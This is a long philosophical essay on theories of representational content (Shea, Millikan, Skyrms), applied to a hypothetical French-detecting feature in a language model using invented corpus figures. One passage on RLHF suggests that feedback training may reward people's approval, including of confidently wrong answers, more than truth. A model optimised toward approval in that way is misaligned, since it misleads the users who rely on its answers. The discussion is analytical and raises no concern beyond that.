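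The algorithm requirement matters most for systems with several stages, such as neural networks. Shea imagines training ALCOVE, a small artificial network, to sort objects into box A or box B. Training keeps connection weights that lead to correct sorting and replaces those that don't, so correct sorting becomes a task function. Activity in one unit of the middle layer raises the probability of several conditions. These include, from the strongest correlation to the weakest, a pattern of activity in the input units, a set of visible features, one particular object, and any object of category A.

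Shea concludes that the unit represents the particular object. The network first recognises which object it has been given, then assigns it to a category. If we took the middle layer to represent categories already, we would miss the recognition step and explain less about how the network sorts objects correctly.

### The evidential test and the indeterminacy that remains

Shea also proposes a practical test for UE information. A correlation is a good candidate for a component's content if strengthening it would improve performance the most and weakening it would harm performance the most. Suppose the machine is at a certain position 95 percent of the time when r indicates that position. Raising this to 100 percent would help the machine reach the power source more often. Strengthening the correlation between r and brightness would help less, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

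The test can give the wrong answer, for example if a backup mechanism keeps performance from falling when a correlation weakens. Shea also restricts the test to natural properties, since otherwise it could select an artificial condition such as "the machine is at this position and there is no noise anywhere in the system". In ALCOVE's middle layer, the test doesn't distinguish between the particular object and its category. Confusing two objects of the same category does no harm, so strengthening either correlation improves sorting by the same amount. Shea has to rely on the algorithm to choose between them.

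Some indeterminacy remains even when a system meets all these requirements, and Shea accepts it. The frog's cells could represent either the biological group of flies or flying nutritious objects, because both explain the frog's success equally well. In the machine, t could represent the location of a power source or of something worth reaching. Shea does not think that systems this simple make distinctions as fine as the ones we make with words.

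Shea expects less indeterminacy in systems with more components, because their contents have to fit together. In one of his examples, a system in the prefrontal cortex judges either the colour or the motion of a display of dots, depending on which one will earn a reward. One state could represent either that most of the dots are red or that red predominates in the display as a whole. The state that represents the basis for reward has the same two possible readings. The system's choices make sense only if we read both states the same way, which rules out the mixed combinations.

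### Egan's charge that the account is pragmatic

In *Content is pragmatic*, Frances Egan (2020) argues that Shea gets determinate content only by relying on what theorists prefer in an explanation. She points out that flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the frog's cell to fire. All three relations are objective, and the relation to food is no more direct than the others. Once we describe the task as getting nutrients, an explanation that mentions food is simpler and clearer, but in her view a preference for clear explanations can't determine what a cell represents. She regards content as a useful gloss on the correlations and thinks scientists could explain the frog's success without it.

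Shea replies that "unmediated" refers to the causes of stabilisation, not to what makes the cell fire. In his example, a rat sets off from location L in a maze and reaches food by an efficient route, which reinforces its behaviour. A cell active at the start correlates with being at L, but also with a small black dot on the floor and the angles between visible landmarks. Only the rat's being at L caused its route to lead efficiently to the food. Similarly, being black does not cause a fly to nourish a frog. Shea also denies that correlations could replace content, because they may explain how a system reliably produces an outcome but not why the outcome counts as a success.

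This seems a good answer for the frog, where one state leads directly to one action, but it is less complete for the earlier stages of a complex system. Shea discusses a visual system that uses colour and local motion to compute which way a whole object is moving. He acknowledges that colour is not among the causes of stabilisation in this case. It enters the explanation because the external conditions must make the final condition more probable in a way that matches how the internal states produce the final state. This requirement is also causal, so it does not depend on anyone's interests. But several sets of conditions may meet it, and choosing the most explanatory set, as Shea does for ALCOVE, leaves more room for Egan's objection.

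### The task function of a language model

To apply the theory to a language model, we need to know what counts as success for the model. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's account of function to answer this. The paper is about structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations in the world, as on a map. Its answer also applies to correlations, because both parts of Shea's theory use the same notion of a task function.

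In pre-training, a model predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual token. Williams concludes that the task function at this stage is to produce probable continuations. These are often true, but the training procedure doesn't penalise a continuation for being false. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams argues that this can give the model the task of producing appropriate and true answers.

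Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but few people had heard about it. A model that still gave Warsaw as the capital would succeed at predicting text but fail at answering correctly.

Williams's conclusion about the second stage depends on what the feedback rewards. The scores come from a model of people's preferences, and people sometimes prefer a confident answer that is wrong. Shea requires stabilisation to be direct, so approval may be a better candidate for the task function than truth. Approval and truth are hardest to separate where reviewers can easily check the answers.

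Researchers also disagree about whether either stage lets a model represent anything beyond text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that pre-training concerns probabilistic relations between words, which makes it doubtful that this stage gives a model functions directed at the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), however, argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that causal-informational relations, together with a history of selection or learning, can connect internal states to the world, even in a model trained only on text. The three labels for the French-text feature largely avoid this dispute because they all describe the text itself.

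### UE information and the French-text feature

On Shea's theory, a feature's content depends on how the rest of the network uses it, which the invented corpus does not include. If no later layer responds to this direction, the feature has no content, however well a probe can detect French from it. Williams makes the same point with an example from Shea's earlier work. Slight differences in colour between neurons may happen to match some pattern in the world, but they represent nothing if no process in the brain responds to them.

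Suppose the model has only been pre-trained, and later layers respond to the feature by raising the probability of common French words. This improves predictions when the text is French. The feature's correlation with non-English text could explain the improvement only if we added that most of the non-English tokens that activate the feature are French. Its correlation with French legal text would cover just 900 of the 8,000 French tokens that activate the feature. So "French text" gives the best explanation of the three labels.

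The evidential test gives the same result. Shea imagines changing the world to strengthen a correlation, but with a network it is easier to imagine changing when the feature is active:

| Correlation to strengthen | Change in the feature's activity | Likely effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| French legal text | Active on 100 more tokens, inactive on 9,100 where it was active | Worse, because 7,100 other French tokens lose the useful adjustment |
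| French text of any kind | Active on 12,000 more tokens, inactive on 2,000 where it was active | Better, because the adjustment now occurs on French text and nowhere else |
| Non-English text of any kind | Active on 190,100 more tokens, inactive on 100 where it was active | Worse, because the model now expects French words in many other languages |

The best label for the feature would change if later layers used it differently, even if the correlations stayed the same. If those layers only lowered the probability of English words, "non-English text" would best explain the success. If they only raised the probability of French legal terms, the best label would be "French legal text". Such text makes up only 9 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, but that is 90 times its share of the corpus, so a modest increase in the probability of French legal terms could still improve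 predictions.

A fourth candidate, "the next word is French", may do better than the other three. Pre-training rewards correct prediction of the next token, so raising the probability of French words helps when the next word is French. The fact that the text so far is French explains this success only because French words usually follow French text. By Shea's definition, that explanation seems to be mediated, which would favour the fourth candidate.

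Shea's treatment of ALCOVE suggests a reply. If the network first identifies the language of the text and then uses it to predict the next word, we explain its success better by giving these two steps different contents. The feature would then represent that the text is French. But this depends on how the network computes its predictions, which we can't learn from the correlations in the corpus.

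Later training could also change what the feature represents. Suppose it rewards the model for replying in the user's language, and the feature now causes the model to write in French. Shea distinguishes descriptive content, which represents how things are, from directive content, which specifies what to bring about. The feature might represent that the user is writing in French, or it might be an instruction to reply in French. To decide between these, a researcher would need to know what activates the feature, how later layers use it, and which of its effects the training rewarded.

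## Millikan: natural signs that hold within a local domain

Shea's theory allows a correlation to count as information in any domain where it holds for a single reason. Ruth Millikan ties the domain to whoever uses the sign. On her view, the same footprint can be a sign of quail in one wood and of pheasant in the next. She has revised this view several times since 2000, largely because it is hard to say which cases belong to the domain.

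### Soft information

Millikan's *What Has Natural Information to Do with Intentional Representation?* (2000), an appendix to *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, starts from Jerry Fodor's remark that if content depends on information, a creature that can't distinguish Xs from Ys can't have a concept that applies to Xs but not Ys. Millikan replies that this follows only from Dretske's strict notion of information, and that most of what an animal needs to know isn't available in that form. With a softer notion, a creature can represent Xs even if it would mistake a Y for one.

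Soft information rests on correlations that may be imperfect, but in a passage that Stegmann quotes, Millikan requires a reason, "grounded in natural necessity", why the correlation lasts for a while or holds in different parts of the same area. Kiritani (2008), in *Proper Names and Local Information*, argues that this fills a gap in Dretske's account, which does not make clear which instances of a sign the correlation covers. For Millikan, it covers the instances that recur within a local domain because of the same kind of connection. Readings on working fuel gauges therefore carry information about fuel, even though some broken gauges also read "full".

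### A link, a domain and a history of use

Millikan's 2004 book, *Varieties of Meaning*, calls the carriers of this information locally recurrent natural signs. Suppose quail and pheasants leave identical tracks. Chediak (2014) explains in *Representação e contexto* that, on Dretske's theory, such tracks carry no information about which species made them, because both species produce the same signal. For Millikan, the place where a track occurs is part of the sign, so a track of this shape means quail in a wood where quail live and pheasant in a wood where pheasants live. Similarly, geese flying south at a certain place and time mean that winter is coming there.

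The correlation must also persist for a reason. Often the reason is causal, as when quail make the tracks, but two independent chains of events may also run in parallel. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, swimming north along the field lines takes them down to water with less oxygen, which suits them. Neither the slope of the field nor the low oxygen causes the other, but magnetic north is still a dependable guide there because both persist. In the southern hemisphere the lines slope the other way, so bacteria must swim south to reach the bottom.

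In a review of the book, Shea explains that the domain extends as far as the reason for the correlation does. A certain face remains a sign of one's mother for years because people's features change slowly. An animal doesn't have to know where the domain ends, as long as it has some rough way of staying inside it. Just living there may be enough.

Millikan gives no figure for how strong the correlation must be. She says it must be "strong enough to have actually influenced sign use", either through natural selection over generations or through learning by individual animals. Stegmann notes the past tense, which excludes correlations that animals could use but never have. If no fox has ever hunted by the tracks in a certain wood, the tracks carry no local information for foxes until their correlation with quail has shaped what foxes do, however strong that correlation is. Stegmann concludes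 that local information is a relation among the sign, what it signifies and a user. Millikan's claim that organisms "tap into" channels of information is then misleading, because there are only correlations before organisms use them.

On his reading, a correlation becomes information only by influencing an animal, so information can't explain how the animal first learned to respond to the correlation. The correlation itself has to explain that.

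Stegmann also finds it unclear whether Millikan means probability raising or a high degree of coincidence. Her examples, such as bee dances and beaver tail splashes, fit both. He suggests adding probability raising as an explicit condition, because she describes local information as "at root an epistemic notion", and animals seem to need probability raising to learn.

### From correlations to affordances

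Shea offered his 2007 definition of correlational information as a more precise version of Millikan's local information. In a reply published that year, Millikan rejected it, arguing that simple representational systems depend on locally recurrent information instead. She complained, in a passage Scarantino quotes, that Shea's description "does not capture anything definite", because it includes no rule for choosing the domain. A single bacterium lies within infinitely many regions that someone could draw on a map, and the correlation between north and low oxygen varies from region to region. She also denied that we need natural information to explain why behaviour succeeds when the representations behind it are true.

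In *Natural Signs* (2012), Millikan proposed to solve the problem by treating natural information as an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for an opportunity for action that the environment offers a particular animal. In a 2013 paper, Millikan added that the relevant cases are those that the animal or its species has sampled. The ancestors of northern bacteria sampled northern waters, so what happens in the south doesn't affect what north means for them. On this view, something is a sign only relative to an animal that would use it, as is true of food and shelter.

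Scarantino welcomes this proposal but sees it as a special case of his own theory, since the frequencies in an animal's sample are one kind of background data. On both views, information is relative to a user but still objective, just as a tree can be objectively climbable for a squirrel.

### The fizzing bomb and Suzy's mitten

Millikan also argues in the 2013 paper that natural signs don't need correlations. She says a significant correlation requires many repetitions, but some signs occur with what they signify only once. For example, the fizzing of a particular bomb is a sign that it is about to explode, and Suzy's mitten on the walk to the side door is a sign that she is home from school.

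Millikan replaces correlation with the non-accidental repetition of a pattern. An ordinary correlation is a very small pattern that repeats many times, but a complex pattern may repeat only once, in a nearby place. The more detail the two occurrences share, the less likely they are to match by accident.

Scarantino replies that the objection works only if a probability is a frequency in a series of repeated cases. He prefers to treat probability as either the support that evidence gives a hypothesis or the degree of belief that is rational given that evidence. Both interpretations allow probabilities for single events. Seeing the mitten gives someone more reason to believe that Suzy is home, so the mitten raises the probability that she is. Other evidence can contribute too, such as her violin recital ending at three.

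This answers the objection as Millikan stated it. But most of the evidence that makes the belief rational comes from familiar regularities, such as children dropping things on their way indoors. These regularities also explain why the mitten is a sign, even if nobody has seen this mitten on this walk before.

Millikan's 2017 book, *Beyond Concepts*, takes a similar approach and brings correlation back. In *Summary Notes*, which Millikan lightly edited, the philosopher Dorit Bar-On describes the mitten and the fizzing as indirect signs. A bomb maker named Bluster has calculated from a chain of causal correlations that fizzing will precede the explosion. If people had observed enough bombs of this kind, the fizzing could serve as a direct sign. *Beyond Concepts* also defines correlational information in terms of one kind of state raising the probability of another, which settles Stegmann's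 doubt about what "correlation" means.

An individual sign still carries information only if what it signifies is the case and is connected with the sign in the usual way. To use the sign, an animal must live where the correlation holds, be able to recognise the sign and encounter enough examples. It may also have to read other signs that mark the boundaries of the domain.

Like Shea's definition, the 2017 book sets no minimum strength for the correlation. It also relaxes the requirement that Stegmann criticised. As Bar-On explains, information can exist before anyone interprets it, but it is information because it can be interpreted. On this version, the quail tracks could carry information for foxes that have never used them, as long as foxes can learn to use them.

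### The training corpus as the domain

The sign users Millikan discusses are bacteria, bees, birds and people. This section extends her theory to trained networks, which is an inference from her premises that she does not propose herself. If a sign's domain consists of the cases its user has sampled, the natural candidate for a language model's domain is its training text. For the French-text feature, that would be the invented corpus of 1,000,000 tokens.

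This choice removes some rivals. Suppose the feature would respond just as strongly to Occitan, a language related to French, but the corpus contains no Occitan. On Dretske's theory, the possibility of Occitan might prevent the feature from carrying information about French. On Millikan's, the feature can be a local sign of French even though it can't distinguish the two languages, just as a track can be a sign of quail in a wood without pheasants.

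Training also makes the idea that a correlation "influenced sign use" fairly exact. Language models learn by gradient descent. After each batch of text, gradient descent slightly changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes its input) to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable.

To see how a correlation affects a weight, consider a simplified network that predicts only whether the next word is French. One weight, v, determines how much the feature raises the score for "French" when it is active. Let p be the probability that the network currently gives to a French word. If the next word is French, gradient descent changes v by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If it isn't, the change is proportional to −p. Suppose the next word is French on 8,000 of the 10,000 tokens where the feature is active. If p is the same on all of them, the average change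 is proportional to

0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × (−p) = 0.8 − p.

Early in training, the network might predict French words at their overall rate in the corpus, so p is 0.02. The average change is then proportional to 0.78, and v grows. As the predictions improve, p approaches 0.8 and v stops growing.

The initial value of 0.78 is the posterior minus the prior, so a correlation affects v at this stage only if the feature changes the probability of a French word. Later, the effect also depends on what the network already predicts. If another feature has already brought p to 0.8, v doesn't change on average, however strongly this feature correlates with French. Similarly, a rat learns little about a tone when a light already predicts the shock.

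So a strong correlation in the corpus may never have influenced how the network uses a feature. Such a feature carries no local information about French for the network under the 2004 condition, but it still could under the 2017 account, because the network was capable of learning to use it.

The calculation also shows how many correlations meet the 2004 condition. Suppose the network predicts which of four kinds of word comes next, and the next word is always of the same kind as the current token. Starting from the corpus rates, the feature's average effect on each score is proportional to these differences:

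| Kind of word | Posterior minus prior |
|---|---|
| French legal text | +0.089 |
| Other French text | +0.691 |
| Other non-English text | +0.01 |
| English text | −0.79 |

Gradient descent would train the network to assign lower probability to English words, as well as higher probability to French ones, when the feature is active. The feature's correlations with French and with non-English text would both have influenced how the network uses it, so this condition does not determine whether the label should be "French" or "non-English".

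### Fine-tuning, and signs that change as the network learns

Quail tracks look the same whether or not foxes have learned to follow them, but a feature direction forms during training, together with the weights that respond to it. While the network was training on much of the corpus, it may not have had the feature, or activity along the same direction may have correlated with something else. A researcher can run the finished network over the whole corpus and count how often the feature is active on French text, but the network did not learn to use the feature from those activations.

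Millikan's account of communication is a closer comparison than the tracks. Selection shapes both a bee dance and the response to it, so the sign and its use develop together. Bar-On reports that Millikan extends this account to signs that some systems inside an animal produce and others use.

Fine-tuning, the further training that many models go through, adds a second set of cases. Suppose the feature is active on 5,000 tokens of the new data, 1,000 of them French and 4,000 Italian. The probability of French given the feature is 0.8 in the first corpus, 0.2 in the new data and 0.6 in the two combined. The combined figure gives every token equal weight, but the two stages may have changed the network by very different amounts per token.

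The example of the two woods suggests treating the stages as separate domains. The feature might mean French in ordinary documents, and French or Italian in conversations. This requires the network to detect which domain it is in and use the feature accordingly. The special formatting that often marks a conversation could be the boundary sign Millikan describes.

If the network uses the feature in the same way in both settings, the feature's history is mixed. Millikan discusses a similar case in which a person collects information about one twin and then mistakenly adds information about the other, until a single mental element stands for both. According to Bar-On, Millikan sees no sharp point at which this happens and no theoretical need to find one. A feature could likewise become equivocal during fine-tuning, and the theory would then not assign it a single language.

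### Text as a record of other signs

A language model's samples consist of text, but text contains many signs. Millikan argues in *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs* that when a conventional sign is true, and became true in the normal way, it is also a locally recurrent natural sign. For example, a weather report can be a natural sign of rain. Kiritani makes a similar argument about proper names. Speakers adopt a name from earlier speakers, in a chain that leads back to the thing it names, so within a language community, uses of the name refer to that thing more often than uses of other words do.

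This could give a feature information about things beyond the text. A feature might indicate the name "Lyon", and the name might indicate the city. But it's less clear that the correlation with the city influenced how the network uses the feature. The amount of oxygen in the water affects bacteria directly, whereas a city affects a language model only through what people have written about it, and the same sentences would produce the same weights even if they were all false. If indirect influence is enough, the 2004 condition is met, because what people write about Lyon usually depends on Lyon. The feature would still carry no information about the city when the text is false, since Millikan requires natural information to be true.

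### Who uses a feature, and what it means to them

The later layers that respond to a feature are the best candidates for its users. One layer might use the feature to raise the probability of French words while another uses it to select the quotation marks common in French books, so the same activity could be a sign of language for the first layer and of typographic style for the second.

A researcher with a probe is also a user, but the researcher's samples are the examples used to train the probe. The researcher may find that the feature is a useful sign of something that no later layer responds to. As Bar-On explains, Millikan accepts that an animal's inner states may carry a lot of natural information that its own systems can't use, and she doesn't count that information as part of the states' content. A successful probe therefore shows what a researcher can learn from a feature, which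 may be more than the network uses.

Millikan's conditions on individual signs also give different results for different tokens. On the 900 French legal tokens where the feature is active, all three labels are true. On the other 7,100 French tokens, only "French text" and "non-English text" are true, and on the 100 English tokens none of the three is.

"Non-English text" is true of the 1,900 tokens in other languages, but non-English text must also accompany the feature for the usual reason. If the two correlate mainly because the feature responds to French, a Spanish token that happens to contain a French-looking word doesn't meet this condition. That would favour "French text" as the label, although every French token is also non-English. The condition also allows another candidate label. If the feature responds to common French words such as "dans" and "est", it is connected more directly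 to the presence of those words than to the language.

The choice between "the text is French" and "the next word is French" doesn't have to depend on natural information. As Shea explains in his review, Millikan's theory of inner representations is a form of teleosemantics, so their content depends on the conditions under which their users have succeeded. If the later layers use the feature to raise the probability of French words, they succeed when the next word is French. Millikan's theory therefore seems to favour "the next word is French". Shea could reject this result by appealing to the steps of the network's algorithm, but Millikan's theory doesn't require content to fit those steps.

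## Skyrms: content as a list of changes in probability

On the view Brian Skyrms published in 2010, a signal's content is the complete list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the states the world might be in. Skyrms therefore includes all the conditions a signal correlates with, whereas Shea and Millikan both try to pick the content out from among them. He defines content without referring to function, history or use, so if the definition works, a signal can have content because of its probabilities alone.

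### Senders and receivers

*Signals* (Skyrms 2008), a draft of the 2010 book, starts from the signalling game, a model that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. The game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender observes a randomly chosen state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. In the simplest version, both players get a payoff if the act suits the state and nothing if it doesn't. The signals have no meaning when the game begins.

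Lewis's players choose rationally, but Skyrms replaces rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the model can also apply to monkeys or bacteria. *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (LaCroix, 2025) describes one learning rule in terms of urns. The sender has an urn for each state, which at first contains one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which at first contains one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state, and the receiver draws one from the urn for the signal sent. If the act suits the state, both players put their balls back and add another of the same kind, which makes the same choices more likely next time.

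With two equally probable states, two signals and two acts, this process leads with probability 1 to what Lewis calls a signalling system, in which each state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. Chance determines which signal goes with which state.

### The informational content vector

Skyrms writes the content of a signal m as a vector, or ordered list of numbers, with one entry for each state:

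⟨ log₂ [P(s₁|m) / P(s₁)], log₂ [P(s₂|m) / P(s₂)], … ⟩

Each entry in the vector is the log-ratio measure that the Difference Maker Theory also uses. Suppose there are four equally probable states. While the sender still chooses signals at random, every signal has the vector ⟨0, 0, 0, 0⟩. In a signalling system, the signal for the first state has the vector ⟨2, −∞, −∞, −∞⟩. The signal raises that state's probability from 0.25 to 1 and lowers the others to zero, which gives entries of −∞ because Skyrms treats the logarithm of zero as minus infinity.

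The ratio in each entry can also be turned round, as Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, points out:

P(s|m) / P(s) = P(s and m) / [P(s) × P(m)] = P(m|s) / P(m).

An entry therefore measures both how much more probable the state is given the signal and how much more often the signal occurs in that state than overall. It differs from the log-likelihood ratio, which divides P(m|s) by P(m|not s).

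Dretske's four-state source shows the difference. The signal changes the probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.07, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.06, so its vector is approximately

⟨−1.84, 1.68, −1.84, −2.06⟩.

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a signal multiplies the odds of a state. For the second state, the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:1, a factor of 12, so the log-likelihood ratio is about 3.58, compared with 1.68 on the log-ratio measure. If the signal made this state certain, the log-ratio measure would be 2 and the log-likelihood ratio would be infinite.

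Skyrms separates the content of a signal from the quantity of information it carries. The quantity is an average of the entries, weighted by the posterior probabilities:

0.07 × (−1.84) + 0.8 × 1.68 + 0.07 × (−1.84) + 0.06 × (−2.06) ≈ 0.96 bits.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior probabilities from the priors, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A signal that instead raised the third state to 0.8 and lowered the others to 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06 would carry the same 0.96 bits but have different content.

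A signal also carries information about what the receiver will do, which Skyrms measures in the same way, with acts in place of states. Neither kind of information depends on whether the signal benefits anyone. If a receiver learned to perform the wrong act in every state, the signals could still carry as much information about states and acts as in a signalling system.

Philosophers usually think of content as a proposition, such as "there is a fire", which is true or false. Skyrms treats propositions as a special case. A signal's propositional content is the disjunction of the states it doesn't rule out, meaning those whose entry in the vector isn't −∞. For example, a signal that changes four equal probabilities to 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 has the vector ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩ and the propositional content "state 1 or state 2". Dretske's signal rules nothing out, so it has a vector but no propositional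 content.

### What a receiver needs to know

Scarantino includes the posteriors in his own account because a list of changes leaves them out. He also objects that the list doesn't name the states, but this is partly a matter of notation, because each position in the list stands for a particular state. Isaac adds that a set of possible worlds is also just a mathematical object until someone interprets its members as ways the world might be.

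The missing posteriors matter more. Suppose a signal has the vector ⟨1, −1, 0⟩. The probabilities of the three states may have gone from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, in which case a receiver who had to bet on one state should choose the third. They may instead have gone from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in which case the receiver should choose the first.

Peter Godfrey-Smith made this objection in a 2012 review of Skyrms's book. Figdor's *Shannon + Friston = Content* quotes him as saying that a receiver that learns how the world probably is has no use for learning how far the probabilities have moved, and that a receiver that learns only how far they have moved can't use the signal to guide action. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) therefore writes a signal's informational content as its posteriors. Even a signal that changes no probabilities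 has a list of posteriors, so the paper stipulates that such a signal has no informational content.

Figdor defends Skyrms using predictive coding, a theory in which parts of the brain send each other the errors in their predictions. Such a signal is useful because the next stage can use it to work out what to adjust. This seems right for a receiver that already has the priors, since it can multiply each prior by the corresponding ratio to get the posterior. But Figdor also holds that these error signals are evaluations, not representations. If so, the defence explains why a brain might send changes in probability, but it doesn't show that those changes are what the brain represents about the world.

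### Signals that could be false

In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch objects that on Skyrms's account no signal can have false propositional content. A signal's content excludes a state only if the probability of that state given the signal is zero. Skyrms takes probabilities to be frequencies, so the sender must never send the signal in a state it excludes, but the content would be false only if the sender did so at least once. Birch rejects the option of excluding any state whose probability falls below 0.01, because it brings back Dretske's problems with conjunctions and chains of signals.

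Birch instead proposes that a signal's propositional content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour. A separating equilibrium is a stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. If the current game has no such equilibrium, Birch looks for the smallest change in the game's payoffs that would create one.

He tests this on the Philip Sidney game, a model of begging between relatives. A sender is either healthy or needy and can signal, which lowers its own fitness. A donor can then give up some water, which helps a needy sender more than a healthy one. In some versions, the population settles into a hybrid equilibrium, where needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do, so the signal rules out neither state. But at the nearest separating equilibrium, given biologically plausible values, only needy senders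 signal. The signal therefore means "the sender is needy", and it is false when a healthy sender uses it.

In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) object that the nearest equilibrium may be a poor guide to meaning. Suppose a sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and mixes signals 2 and 3 in state 3. If signal 2 is slightly rarer than signal 3, the sender may use signal 2 for state 2 in the nearest separating equilibrium. Under Birch's rule, signal 2 would then mean state 2, although the sender never sends it in that state and often sends it in state 3.

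#### Functional content

Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, agrees with Skyrms that a simple signal can represent a whole set of probabilities, but doubts that probabilities alone can determine content. When macaques judge which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, researchers can decode the pattern of firing across many neurons into a probability for every direction. But the same pattern carries information about the light on the animal's retina, the number of dots moving together and the eye movement it is about to make. Shea counts only the probabilities of the directions as content, because the monkey's success depends on how later stages of processing use them.

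With Godfrey-Smith and Cao, he turned this idea into a second vector for signalling games, which they call functional content. It applies when selection or learning keeps the players at an equilibrium and the receiver responds to the signal differently from some other signal. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Find the average payoff each player would get if the receiver made the best choice it could without any signals. This is the baseline.
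2. Find the states in which the sender sends the signal and both players do better than their baselines.
3. For each of these states, take the smaller of the two players' gains and multiply it by the state's probability given the signal.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

One of their examples has three equally probable states but only two signals. Sender and receiver get the same payoffs:

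| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with act 1. In state 3, the sender uses signal 2 and the receiver responds with act 3. Without signals, the receiver would do best by always choosing act 3, for an average payoff of 4. Signal 1 brings a payoff of 7 in state 1, a gain of 3, but only 4 in state 2, which is no gain. The signal's informational content is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩, and its functional content is ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "state 1".

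Taken literally, this makes signal 1 false whenever state 2 obtains, even though the players are doing as well as two signals allow. The definition gives a more natural result in a model of courtship, where high-quality males always send a costly signal and low-quality males sometimes do. A male that sends the signal has a probability of 0.5 of being either kind. Only matings with high-quality males benefit both sides, so the functional content is "high-quality male". The signal is false when a low-quality male sends it, and Shea and colleagues call it deception if the female accepts him and is worse off as a result. They also keep informational content, because they think the two notions explain different things.

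#### Contexts of common interest

Skyrms and Barrett accept that a signal's content can differ from the information it carries. If the two were the same, the boy who cried wolf would have meant "there is a wolf or I am fooling you", and nobody could lie. Skyrms and Barrett therefore take a signal's content only from the information it carries when sender and receiver have common interests. Villagers and honest shepherds both gain when "wolf" brings help against a wolf, so the word means wolf even if false alarms are more common. Similarly, the mating flash that predatory fireflies imitate still means that a receptive *Photinus* female is present. Its functional content is the same, because only the predator gains from the imitation.

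They also simulate how a signal could keep its meaning while some senders abuse it, inspired by capuchin monkeys that give false alarm calls to steal bananas. A sender and receiver first learn a reliable alarm by the urn method. The sender then gets chances to use it when there is no predator. It usually learns to lie on those occasions, but the alarm usually keeps its meaning. If such chances make up much more than a quarter of all plays, the lies eventually make the alarm meaningless.

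This is a substantial retreat from the 2010 proposal. The vector could be calculated from probabilities alone, but the later account also needs payoffs to identify the contexts of common interest. Skyrms and Barrett accept that their account assigns no meaning where there are no such contexts.

### Isaac and the evidence from word vectors

Isaac defends the original vector as a complete theory of natural meaning. He requires a semantics to assign each signal a single formal object that captures everything the signal conveys and can be compared with the world, and the vector does this. The vector for smoke has large positive entries for fire, danger and low visibility, and perhaps a large negative entry for thunderstorms. Signals with similar meanings have similar vectors. For example, dark clouds and low air pressure have similar vectors because both precede rain.

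Isaac answers Birch's problem as Stegmann suggested for Scarantino and Piccinini. He holds that smoke carries a true claim about probabilities even when there is no fire. He thinks a signal might still be in error if the probabilities change over time, so that its content reflects correlations that no longer hold, but he leaves this idea for future work.

His most unusual evidence comes from computational linguistics. In 2007 John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy counted how often each word in a large corpus appears near every other word. They described a word t by a vector whose entry for each context word c is log [P(c|t) / P(c)]. This is Skyrms's vector with words in place of states. They varied how many neighbouring words they counted, how they turned the counts into vectors and how they measured the distance between vectors. They tested the results on tasks such as sorting words into categories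 and answering synonym questions from an English exam.

Of all the kinds of vector Bullinaria and Levy tried, the plain ones did worst. The best were the same vectors with every negative entry replaced by zero. Isaac attributes this to the limited size of the corpus, in which two words may fail to appear together just by chance and so get a large negative entry. The positive-only vectors' lead grew when Bullinaria and Levy used a smaller corpus, which fits his explanation but doesn't show that the plain vectors would do best in a large enough one. On Skyrms's account the negative entries are part of a signal's content, so the results support a close variant of his vector rather than the vector itself.

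Isaac also uses the results against Godfrey-Smith, because vectors of posteriors did worse than the positive-only vectors with every distance measure Bullinaria and Levy used. This is good evidence about which numbers are best for finding similarities between words, but it has less bearing on Godfrey-Smith's point, since a receiver deciding how to act has a different task from someone looking for synonyms.

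The experiment also concerns a limited kind of content. Isaac stresses that the vectors capture what words indicate about other words, not what they conventionally mean. The vectors may show that "hypothesize" is closer to "posit" than to "subjugate" without showing what any of these words is about.

### The list of states for a feature

In a signalling game, the modeller writes down the list of states. In Bullinaria and Levy's work, the vocabulary supplies the list. Elsewhere there is no such list, which Birch calls the partition problem. For example, vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah. The monkeys are not at a separating equilibrium if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but they may be if "large cat" is one state. Birch has no solution, and he thinks every theory that bases content on information faces this problem.

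The French-text feature shows how much depends on the list. All the vectors below describe the same 10,000 active tokens in the invented corpus:

| List of states | Vector when the feature is active | Weighted average, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| French legal text; everything else | ⟨6.5, −0.1⟩ | 0.5 |
| Non-English text; English text | ⟨2.3, −6.3⟩ | 2.2 |
| French text; everything else | ⟨5.3, −2.3⟩ | 3.8 |
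| French legal; other French; other non-English; English | ⟨6.5, 5.2, 0.1, −6.3⟩ | 4.2 |
| Each of the 1,000,000 tokens separately | 6.6 for the active tokens, −∞ for the rest | 6.6 |

We can't use the quantity of information to choose a list. Dividing a state into smaller ones never lowers the weighted average, so picking the list with the highest figure would always favour the finest one. The feature has propositional content only on that list, because it rules nothing out on the others. The content is that the token is one of the 10,000 on which the feature is active, which is bound to be true and doesn't help us label the feature.

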